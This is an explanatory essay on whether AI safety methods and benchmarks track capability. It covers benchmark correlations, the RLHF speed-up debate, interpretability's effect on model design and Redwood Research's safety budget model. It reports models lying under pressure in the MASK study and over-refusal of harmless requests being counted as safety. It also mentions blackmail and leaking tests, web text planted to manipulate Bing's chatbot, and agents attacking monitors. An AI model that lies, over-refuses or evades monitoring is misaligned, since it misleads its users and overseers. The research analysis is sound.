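These correlations describe how models differ, so they don't show what happens when researchers apply a safety method to one model, which is what matters for the alignment tax.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Brier score, a common measure of calibration for which lower is better. Take a model that is right a fraction a of the time and always states a confidence of c. In a simple version with two outcomes, right or wrong, its Brier score is

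$$(a - c)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

The first part measures bad calibration, and the second part falls as accuracy rises above one half. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but always claims to be 80% sure. Its score is 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28. If researchers correct its confidence to 60%, the score improves to 0.24. A larger model that is right 80% of the time but always claims certainty is as overconfident as the first model was before the correction, yet it gets a better score than the corrected model, 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

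Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. It is still a reasonable way to compare calibration methods on a single model, because accuracy then stays much the same. A measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 20.1%, so it can also be used to compare different models. Similarly, TruthfulQA's correlation of 81.2% is a good reason to doubt a company that cites a new model's higher score as safety progress, but it doesn't show that a method that raises one model's score works by making the model more capable.

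The main analysis also can't isolate the effect of alignment training, because all 26 models had already received some form of chat training. Comparing them with raw pretrained models gives better evidence. Calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in the chat models, although its correlation with accuracy was low in both groups. Chat training may therefore have damaged a safety property in a way that the correlations don't reveal.

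The conclusion about scalable oversight has a similar weakness. A model's own score on GPQA measures how much science it knows. An oversight experiment can use the same questions to test whether a person who doesn't know the answer can get it from a more knowledgeable model that may be wrong. If people answer 40% of questions correctly alone and 60% with a new method of questioning the same model, the method has improved oversight even though the model is no more capable. The high correlation is a fair reason to criticise researchers who report only the model's own score.

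*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post presenting the findings of *Safetywashing*, drew two objections. In the first, a reader pointed out that a correlation ignores how much scores vary. Suppose every model scores between 50 and 53 on a safety test, in exact order of capability. The correlation is 100%, but a safety method that raises a model's score to 80 has clearly done something that ordinary progress did not. A co-author of the paper agreed in the comments that such a benchmark would be less open to safetywashing.

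Another reader argued that the correlations partly reflect what companies did in the past. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. The author replied that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models researchers include, but are a practical starting point for finding problems that will persist in larger models.

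*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, scores on a general knowledge test correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of attacks and +0.84 with a measure of cultural sensitivity. These correlations shrank to −0.03 and +0.23 once the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages. Most of the apparent link therefore came from some models and some languages doing better overall.

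### Low and negative correlations

A low correlation with general capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that researchers had already defined. About 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates, which count a mildly rude answer and a dangerous one as equal failures. A benchmark can have both faults and still produce scores that are unrelated to capability.

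Strongly negative correlations also need careful interpretation. One benchmark in *Safetywashing* tests knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers, and counts wrong answers as safer. Its correlations with capability were between −81% and −88%. It is close to a capability test with the sign reversed, so a weak model scores well because it lacks this knowledge. The result still matters because it shows that progress which improves truthfulness can also increase the harm a malicious user could do.

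The negative correlation may not hold when developers add safeguards. When another group recently put 1,000 of these questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model refused to answer 666, and the scoring rules counted each refusal as a wrong answer. If the most capable models all refused this often, the correlation could disappear or even become positive.

Honesty is a more useful case because researchers have tried to measure it separately from knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a misleading press statement, then asks it neutral questions about the same fact to find out what it believes. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

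The larger models had more factual knowledge but lied more often. Part of this may come from the scoring, which doesn't count a lie when a model evades the question or has no consistent belief, since small models may have fewer firm beliefs to contradict. But the scoring can't easily explain why, among leading models, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. That gap suggests that developers' training choices matter a great deal.

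### Agents and newer models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each is safe.

One R-Judge score, specificity, is the share of safe records that a model correctly recognises as safe. Its correlation with MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, was 0.85 on the first nine models tested but only 0.16 on the full set of twenty. Two other R-Judge scores, which also give credit for spotting unsafe records, still had correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 with MMLU on the full set. R-Judge can therefore look almost independent of capability or closely tied to it, depending on which score a developer reports.

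The benchmark's headline score has a more basic flaw. A model that labels every record "unsafe" scores 0.69, beating five of the 21 models tested, even though all five have some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

Small samples can also create the appearance of an alignment tax. Among the first seven models, those that completed fewer harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark were worse at recognising safe records on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

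AgentHarm has the opposite problem to TruthfulQA, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets a better safety score than one that succeeds. As agents improve, their safety scores could fall even if they don't become more willing to do harm.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents tend towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, also found a weak link between capability and safety in recent models. It measured capability by models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which had a correlation of about 0.10 with safety. *Safetywashing* treated Chatbot Arena ratings as a measure of alignment instead, but both results suggest that a model people prefer isn't necessarily safe.

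Comparing models from the same company removes some differences between developers. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. The models in each pair differ in more than size, but the comparison gives little reason to expect safety to improve with capability.

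### Whether safety benchmarks measure the same thing

A safety benchmark's correlation with capabilities is easier to interpret if the benchmark measures what its name suggests. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested whether benchmarks do this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), using 53 models. They collected 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings, and grouped the rest under labels such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal. Two benchmarks with the same label should rank models in a similar order.

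The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older models alone don't explain it. Safety benchmarks for bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour were slightly more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other kinds of safety benchmark.

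Benchmarks that used a language model as a judge tended to agree with each other, and sharing this scoring method predicted agreement better than sharing a label did. A developer that switches from a multiple-choice refusal test to one with written answers may therefore rank the same models differently.

Desai and colleagues don't take weak agreement as proof that the benchmarks are bad. Bias against one group in hiring and stereotypes about another in stories could both be real faults with little connection between them. But weak agreement does make a higher score on one bias test poor evidence of less bias in general. It also makes it harder to tell whether safety tracks capability, because safety has no single score to compare with capability.

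Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. As expected, scores for refusing harmful requests were therefore negatively correlated with scores for answering harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. In a study that reports only the first score, overcaution would look like safety progress.

### How to measure differential progress

To find out whether a method improves safety by more than ordinary progress would, researchers can start by testing the same model before and after they apply it. Let s₀ and s₁ be its safety scores before and after, and c₀ and c₁ its capability scores. Let b be the number of safety points that usually come with each extra point of capability. The part of the safety gain that ordinary progress doesn't explain is

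$$D = (s_1 - s_0) - b\,(c_1 - c_0)$$

Suppose a method raises a model's safety score from 60 to 72 and its capability score from 50 to 55. If b is 0.8, a 5-point capability gain would normally bring 4 points of safety, so the method has added the other 8. If b is 2.4, the capability gain would normally bring all 12 points, so D is zero. If safety normally gets worse as capability rises, as honesty did in the MASK study, b is negative. If b is −0.5, the method has added 14.5 points, because it also offset an expected loss of 2.5.

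This calculation shows why a capability gain alone doesn't disqualify a safety method, and why gains in both scores aren't enough to recommend one. It assumes that the usual relationship between the scores is linear, which may not hold for long. TruthfulQA scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions, but later rose with scale. *Safetywashing* suggests that sycophancy might follow the same path.

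The value of b also depends on what counts as ordinary progress. Researchers could compare models that differ only in training compute, to isolate the effect of scale. Or they could track the models that companies release, which also benefit from the companies' own safety work. The second baseline is better for judging the counterfactual effect of research. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, makes the first kind of comparison and reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

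A more direct check is to compare the safety of equally capable models. If a safety method raises a model's capability score from 50 to 55, researchers could train another copy of the original model to 55 by ordinary means and compare the two on safety. This is especially important for a method with a negative alignment tax, because a company that didn't use it would realistically get the same capability improvement some other way.

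After Wang and colleagues adjusted for scores on MMLU and GPQA, a model's developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in safety rankings on a test of blackmail and leaking, and more than half on a test of jailbreaks. Companies can evidently build models that have similar knowledge but quite different levels of safety. The results don't show which of the companies' methods caused these differences, and the study included only a few models from each company.

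*Safetywashing* doubts that researchers can be relied on to hold the model constant. Some early work on image recognition used robustness scores that controlled for capability, but later researchers went back to scores that rise with it. The paper therefore recommends benchmarks designed to control for capability, as the better measure of calibration does. Such benchmarks would help with public rankings, where companies compare finished models and have a reason to choose flattering scores. For judging a single method, testing the same model before and after applying it is still more informative, provided that researchers report both scores.

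Benchmark points also have to correspond to some amount of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests involving self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful requests are also more common, so the weighted failure rate is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. This weighting leaves out severity and can't cover catastrophes that have never happened.

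D also leaves out time, so a method that adds 8 points of safety beyond ordinary progress could still bring the next model sooner.

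## What research on human feedback did to the pace of AI

To estimate how much sooner a safety method brought the next model, people have to guess what would have happened without it. They have argued most about RLHF, because researchers worried about AI risk developed it at OpenAI, which later used it in ChatGPT.

### From safety project to product

Christiano first wrote about training AI on human feedback in 2015, and thought it was the simplest plausible way to align a system. He expected simple versions to run into trouble with advanced systems, since people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to take over. But most researchers he spoke to dismissed the approach because they thought human judgements were too expensive to train on.

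He started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and set out to show they were wrong. At first he considered simulating the human feedback with a program, but his manager Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, convinced him that real feedback would be more persuasive. The first project went surprisingly well, but a prototype with the language models of the time worked poorly.

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI the same year and in 2018 started a larger team to train language models with human feedback. The team finished its first project in 2019. Irving wanted to move on to debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. When he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved RLHF until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the work that produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike took over.

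In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, faster growth than any earlier consumer app.

### Christiano's defence

In an online essay in early 2023, Christiano argued that the early work on RLHF had done more good than harm. His main reason was that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems. Debate and several other proposals for supervising advanced AI use the same ingredients as RLHF, above all a reward model learned from expensive human judgements. Researchers also struggle to interest people in the ways RLHF might fail if nobody has built it and existing models have plenty of simpler faults.

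He thought the research had sped up AI only a little. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people who work on AI, and they aren't trying to speed it up, so they are probably responsible for little of its progress. He also thought RLHF was not yet very important to companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more valuable, it became more likely that somebody else would have developed it.

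Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI most, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had contributed a few tenths of a percent of AI progress in that period, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The percentage and the number of days are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

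One reader replied that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its benefits would have arrived too, so the work was neutral at best. Christiano answered that nearly all research matters because it brings a result sooner or in a better form. That is true of the harm as well as the benefit, so his defence holds only if the early start helped safety more than business. He thinks it did, because OpenAI worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, which let safety researchers start on the next problem.

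The next problem was harder than Christiano had expected. He had hoped that debate and similar methods would start to work on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. He considers this the most compelling argument that the early RLHF work had little impact. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods that suit smaller models.

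One of AE Studio's commenters charged, as other critics have, that RLHF covers up problems. Critics also say that a company whose model seems well behaved may stop looking for the faults that remain. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. They can also train a model with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check whether the model has learned to mislead the weak one. RLHF makes this kind of experiment easier. He thought companies without RLHF would hide the same faults with cruder methods, and would probably adopt RLHF later.

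This is a good answer for research. It is less convincing for companies, because it depends on predicting what they would do if their models kept misbehaving in obvious ways. Christiano thought it was far too optimistic to expect superficial faults to push companies into deeper fixes, but he gave no example of a company in that position.

### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Christiano had badly underestimated the commercial effect. He believed that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success.

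Habryka argued that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. He said the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that companies couldn't stop them from saying controversial things. RLHF gives developers finer control over this, whereas good examples for a model to imitate are difficult to produce. He also doubted that others would have done the same work soon, because no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from the same group at OpenAI.

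Christiano thought other changes explained more of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with the public, while GPT-3 was mainly a tool for software developers. Anyone could try it easily, and the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3 without most people noticing. He expected that a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

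He was also confident that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Habryka didn't accept this as independent evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have chosen other work if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF would help commercialise AI.

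Part of the quarrel was about earlier predictions. Habryka recalled warning people for two years that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. He remembered Christiano replying that this was unlikely, because companies would already be working on RLHF if it were so valuable. Habryka admitted his memory might be wrong. If he remembered correctly, the episode is a reason to distrust Christiano's argument, since companies can overlook a valuable method for years.

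### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Christiano at first thought $10 billion was unreasonable and asked how much money was going into AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion for new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. Another commenter thought this was too high, because a large company spending an extra $50 billion in a year would have to hire about 55,000 people, at $300,000 in pay and $600,000 in equipment per person.

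Christiano also objected that many other things had affected investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, the release of GPT-3 and decisions at Google. If each got this much credit, he thought, the total would be far more than there was to explain. He later conceded that this isn't how independent effects add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because

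$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

So $10 billion is a possible effect for one very successful product.

Measured against Habryka's total, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, a figure Christiano was probably willing to accept. If progress were proportional to spending, a one-year increase of that size would bring later systems forward by about one to two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed that a one-year increase would bring them forward by less than a week, and a general increase in investment by one to two weeks. Overall, he estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

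Habryka's estimate was 8–16 weeks. He thought the money that ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards artificial general intelligence than most AI investment does, so each dollar might do three to five times as much to speed it up. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies. Google and Microsoft struck him as less careful than the leading laboratories, and he expected their involvement to make regulation harder. Another commenter thought the two companies might welcome regulation, because they could afford to comply and smaller rivals could not.

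These estimates are for the whole ChatGPT release. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be four to eight weeks or more. Christiano credited RLHF with much less, and his estimate of a few days covers only his own work. The gap between a few days and 16 weeks is therefore partly because the two men were estimating different things. The rest comes from guesses about how investment turns into progress, and neither had data on that.

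### What OpenAI could have done without RLHF

The closest thing to an experiment was a pair of models that OpenAI offered to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and released it a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better.

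According to OpenAI's documentation, its models might have been trained on different data, so RLHF may not explain the whole difference between them, or other changes may have hidden part of its effect. The older model had also been trained on human ratings, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to human feedback but leaves out what human feedback had already added to GPT-3. Some people count both methods as RLHF. If the same safety research led to both, that research may have had a large effect even if the difference between them is small.

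Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. One commenter pointed out that ordinary tests reveal little about how a model behaves when many people are trying to make it misbehave, which may matter more to a company with a reputation to protect.

Habryka thought Microsoft had run that test by accident. In February 2023 it released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, and the chatbot was openly hostile to some users. Habryka concluded that the best alternative to RLHF produced something no company could profitably sell. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

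Christiano accepted the part of the guess that poor training was to blame. He noted that the Bing chatbot repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and an early Google model didn't, although neither used RLHF. Bing's chatbot also read web pages while it answered, and some users planted text online for it to find. With so many differences, its failure is weak evidence about RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot without RLHF, it would still fail much worse than ChatGPT. That bet would have been a better test, because he made his prediction before the result was known.

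Researchers with safety motives developed RLHF, which OpenAI then used in its most successful product, so safety research can have commercial effects. But nobody can rerun 2022 without RLHF, so it is unclear how long others would have taken to develop it. The best evidence would be a second team that developed the method independently, since the time between the two teams' results would put a rough upper limit on the speed-up. There is no clear case of this for RLHF, because its developers took their experience with them when they moved to Anthropic and DeepMind.

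### Whether slowing down early buys time later

Knowing the exact size of the speed-up wouldn't be enough to determine how much harm it did, because a delay now may lead to faster progress later. Christiano makes this point with the overhang argument, in which an overhang is the unused potential that builds up when people underestimate AI or underinvest in it. He argues that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and spent less on them. Once they noticed their mistake, spending would have jumped and AI would have improved more abruptly.

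Christiano would prefer the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train instead of $1 billion, because developers who already spend heavily have less room to increase spending suddenly. He also expects researchers to do most useful safety work when they have systems that are close to dangerous. He concluded that the overhang cancels most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

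The argument depends on whether spending later catches up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI has to pass through four levels before it becomes dangerous, and most useful safety research is possible only at the last two. With RLHF, each level takes 12 months. Without it, the first two take 15 months each. If spending then catches up and the last two take only 9 months each, dangerous AI still arrives after 48 months, but avoiding RLHF has made things worse because researchers have 18 months with advanced systems instead of 24. If the last two levels still take 12 months each, dangerous AI arrives six months later and researchers still have 24 months with advanced systems.

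In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue for slower development. They point out that if AI develops twice as fast, each generation of systems is available for safety research for only half as long before the next one replaces it, so researchers get less done at every level of capability. Their argument is about countries that race throughout, so it assumes that AI spends less time at every level. Christiano's argument is about a delay at the early levels that later spending partly makes up. The two arguments are compatible, and how to judge RLHF depends on how much of the delay would have lasted, which nobody has measured.

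Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many dangers call for laws, international agreements and stronger institutions, which take time however good AI becomes. If advanced AI arrives later, there is more time to put these in place, even if researchers get no extra time with the advanced systems themselves. But governments may not start preparing until they notice the technology. One commenter on Christiano's essay expected sudden breakthroughs such as ChatGPT to make the public more willing to support regulation.

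### A break-even calculation

The figures in this calculation are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a year of extra preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by v percentage points, and a piece of research brings dangerous AI forward by w weeks. The research must then lower the chance of catastrophe by more than

$$\frac{v \times w}{52}$$

If v is 2, a one-week speed-up costs about 0.04 points. This table shows the safety benefit needed to break even under other assumptions:

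| Speed-up | A year is worth 0.5 points | A year is worth 2 points | A year is worth 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1 week | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4 weeks | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 16 weeks | 0.15 | 0.62 | 1.85 |

Suppose that RLHF lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points, and that an extra year would lower it by 2 points. A speed-up of 2.6 weeks, which is within Christiano's range for the ChatGPT release, would then cancel the benefit of the research. A speed-up of 8–16 weeks, as Habryka estimates, would clearly outweigh the benefit, even if RLHF caused only half of it. If an extra year would lower the chance by only 0.5 points, the research would reduce risk overall for any speed-up of up to about ten weeks.

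On the overhang argument, the effective speed-up is smaller. If later spending would have made up three-quarters of a four-week delay, the speed-up does only as much harm as a one-week speed-up would, and the research passes the test again.

How much a lost week matters also depends on which week is lost. Christiano thought that a week in 2018 was worth little, because few people were working to reduce AI risk. This is right if the safety field grows in response to progress in AI, because faster progress then makes the field grow sooner. If the field instead grows steadily over time, faster progress removes a week from the end, when far more people are working on safety.

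The benefit of 0.1 points is as uncertain as the harm. If other people would have developed RLHF two years later, the benefit is only what safety researchers gained from having it two years early. If RLHF fails on advanced systems, that benefit must come mostly from better methods that build on it.

The formula also leaves out changes in how careful companies are. If the race that followed ChatGPT made them less careful, and this added 0.2 points of risk, the research would fail even if it hadn't brought dangerous AI forward at all. Habryka's worry about Google and Microsoft may therefore matter more than how many weeks sooner dangerous AI arrives.

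### Interpretability and new model designs

RLHF made existing kinds of model more useful. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has influenced the design of new ones.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for their interpretability work. An induction head is a part of a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will follow again. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, the next "Ada" makes "Lovelace" more likely. The researchers gave indirect evidence that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

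The models in that study were transformers, the design behind most language models. Transformers use attention, which compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models need less computation on long texts because they update a fixed-size memory with each word, but they used to be worse at language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used the Anthropic work to find out why. They gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, the model had to recall the symbol that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it saw pairs of letters and numbers and had to give the number paired with one of the letters. The older state space designs struggled, which suggested that they were bad at remembering what followed a particular event and at comparing distant words.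 The researchers then designed a layer called H3 to do both.

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. H3 closed most of the gap, and a version that kept two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer.

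Other teams followed the same approach. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used recall and induction tasks from interpretability research to design a layer that matched transformers with 20% less training compute. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made what a state space model remembers or ignores depend on each word, an idea they took partly from induction heads. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

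At first, many safety researchers weren't very worried. *Interpretability externalities case study*, an online post about H3, called it unlikely that designs of this type would become the state of the art. A commenter on the post knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had lasted as models grew.

That prediction now looks wrong. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, a layer that also keeps a fixed-size memory. They reported that a model combining it with ordinary attention outperformed one that used ordinary attention in every layer. The Chinese company Moonshot then used the layer in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights it released in July 2026.

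According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of K3's 93 layers are of this kind, and its successor K3.1 Pro keeps all of them. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* cites Moonshot's figure that this and other changes to the model's design and training together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as before.

Induction heads are linked to Kimi K3, but only loosely. Kimi Delta Attention extends an earlier layer called Gated DeltaNet. *FlyWheel* (2026) cites the paper that introduced that layer, which is subtitled "Improving Mamba2 with delta rule", and Mamba2 is the successor to Mamba. But state space models and forms of attention that need less compute existed before Anthropic described induction heads, and researchers had already used associative recall as a test. Someone investigating why state space models were bad at language might well have found the same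 weakness without interpretability.

Potts (2025), a Stanford interpretability researcher, says in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models such as H3. He offers this as a reply to people who think interpretability has achieved nothing practical. In August 2025, he had no similar success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, for example, people noticed the fault from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the model's instructions. If Potts is right about both, interpretability improved capabilities before it did much for safety.

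### Whether to publish interpretability research

Concern about H3 helped to prompt *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a post about research into how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. The post argues for publishing on the grounds that alignment is probably too hard for a few isolated groups, and that publication lets others check and extend the work, attracts new researchers and helps them build careers. It also gives reasons against publishing. Understanding models better can suggest improvements and help developers test their ideas faster, most readers of machine learning conference papers care more about capabilities than alignment, and nobody can take back a published idea.

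The post recommends deciding case by case how widely to share research. Researchers would show work with a high risk of advancing capabilities to a small trusted group first, and publish low-risk work widely. A fundamental insight into how networks learn would call for more caution than another example of a known mechanism.

Researchers who commented on the post disagreed about how much secrecy was worthwhile. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wanted a large community that shared its results internally and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish. If publishing a result would do more harm than good, he argued, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He feared that secrecy would hold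 back a young field.

Another commenter saw no reason to treat interpretability as a special case, and thought researchers should hold back any result they strongly suspected would advance capabilities. Someone else guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. That is far more than the few tenths of a percent that Christiano attributed to his own work, though the 10% estimate covers a whole field.

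Critics of open publication also argue that capabilities researchers will benefit more from any insight because there are more of them and their work is easier. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make AI capable may add little if many already exist, while one more way to align it could be very valuable if there are hardly any. This is a fair reply, but it applies only if the insight leads to an alignment method. Another commenter therefore wanted researchers to focus on what models value, since general discoveries about how models work are more likely to help capabilities.

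Experience with earlier papers is a poor guide to the risk of the next one. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* warns that a few findings probably account for most of the impact, so a sixth paper may do harm even if the first five did none. The harm can also take years to appear. Three and a half years passed between the H3 paper and the release of Kimi K3's weights, and for much of that time it was reasonable to think the new designs would never reach a leading model.

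## What AI companies adopt when safety is cheap and when it is costly

Which companies use a safety method affects both how much it lowers risk and how much it speeds up AI. The case for lowering the alignment tax assumes that companies adopt cheap safety measures and leave out expensive ones. Cost does affect what they adopt, but so does pressure from staff, governments and the public. Sometimes they have no method that works, however much they spend.

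### The safety–usefulness model

In a model described by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness to make its AI safer. This amount is its safety budget. Within that budget, the developer chooses the safety measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost.

People who want more safety can develop better methods, which move the safety–usefulness frontier so that developers get more safety for the same loss of usefulness. They can also try to increase the safety budget, which moves the developer along the frontier towards more safety and less usefulness. A small increase might lead the developer to add one more safety measure, while a very large one might lead it not to train or deploy a model whose risks it can't control.

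Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can choose among three measures:

| Measure | Usefulness lost | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2% | 3 points |
| Longer testing | 4% | 4 points |
| Restricted access | 6% | 6 points |

With a safety budget of 6%, the developer's best choice is monitoring and longer testing, which together remove 7 points. If researchers halve the cost of restricting access, the developer can combine restricted access with monitoring and remove 9 points. If costs stay the same but the budget doubles to 12%, it can adopt all three measures and remove 13 points.

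The model works well for what Redwood Research calls a rushed reasonable developer. This developer shares the aims and beliefs of people who want more safety, but it can't take its time. For example, it may have a rival a year behind and think it would be disastrous if the rival caught up.

The model can also apply to a developer that cares less about risk, if safety-minded people can bargain with it directly. For example, its staff might threaten to quit unless it makes changes up to some total cost. Since the staff choose the changes, they will ask for those that remove the most risk for that cost. They can also check whether the company keeps its word, because they work there.

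Lowering the alignment tax improves safety in both cases, but pressing a developer to give up more usefulness for safety may not. A rushed developer may value usefulness partly because its AI can prevent catastrophes that other people would cause. If it has already balanced that risk correctly against the risk from its own AI, giving up more usefulness could increase the total risk.

### When outsiders judge safety differently

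The model fails when a company adopts safety measures to satisfy people who judge safety differently, because the company then chooses whatever satisfies them with the least sacrifice, even if it removes little risk. Suppose the public mainly wants an AI system to stop being rude, and a filter for rude answers makes the system 1% less useful but does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A company under public pressure will add the filter. If researchers then halve the cost of monitoring, the company may still not adopt monitoring, because nobody is asking for it.

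Redwood Research gives several examples of such pressure. Employees may criticise their company without having thought much about which risks matter. Outside assessors concentrate on the risks they can justify to their audience. Lawmakers have to choose safety measures in advance and prefer ones that inspectors can check. Company lobbyists may also change the rules.

A law that set a maximum level of risk and let companies decide how to stay below it would avoid some of these problems. Redwood Research thinks such a law is unlikely to work that way, because it expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover each year, and thinks a government that believed those figures would do much more than set a limit. If a law required companies to show their risk was below some threshold, Redwood Research would expect the risk assessments to be wrong.

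When outsiders drive adoption, it matters how hard it is to get a company to accept a measure. This depends on the alignment tax, but also on how easily people understand the request, which groups support it and whether anyone can verify compliance. Research on the alignment tax helps only with the first of these. Redwood Research therefore also values methods that work even if a company isn't sincere about them. One is AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned. Outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than alignment. A reader of Redwood's post worried that AI agents with better hacking skills could attack the monitoring systems and undo many of the gains.

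Redwood Research expects both kinds of situation to arise as AI becomes dangerous. It still thinks a few people inside companies could reduce risk considerably with techniques that require little sacrifice, but it now puts more emphasis on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

### Whether capability research increases the safety budget

Redwood Research also argues that capability research can increase a reasonable developer's safety budget. If each extra bit of progress is worth less to a developer than the last, the developer will give up more progress for safety as it becomes more powerful.

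Suppose a developer needs 10 steps of progress a month to stay ahead of its rival and gains little from further steps. If it can make 11, it can give up one for safety, and if a new training method lets it make 14, it can give up four.

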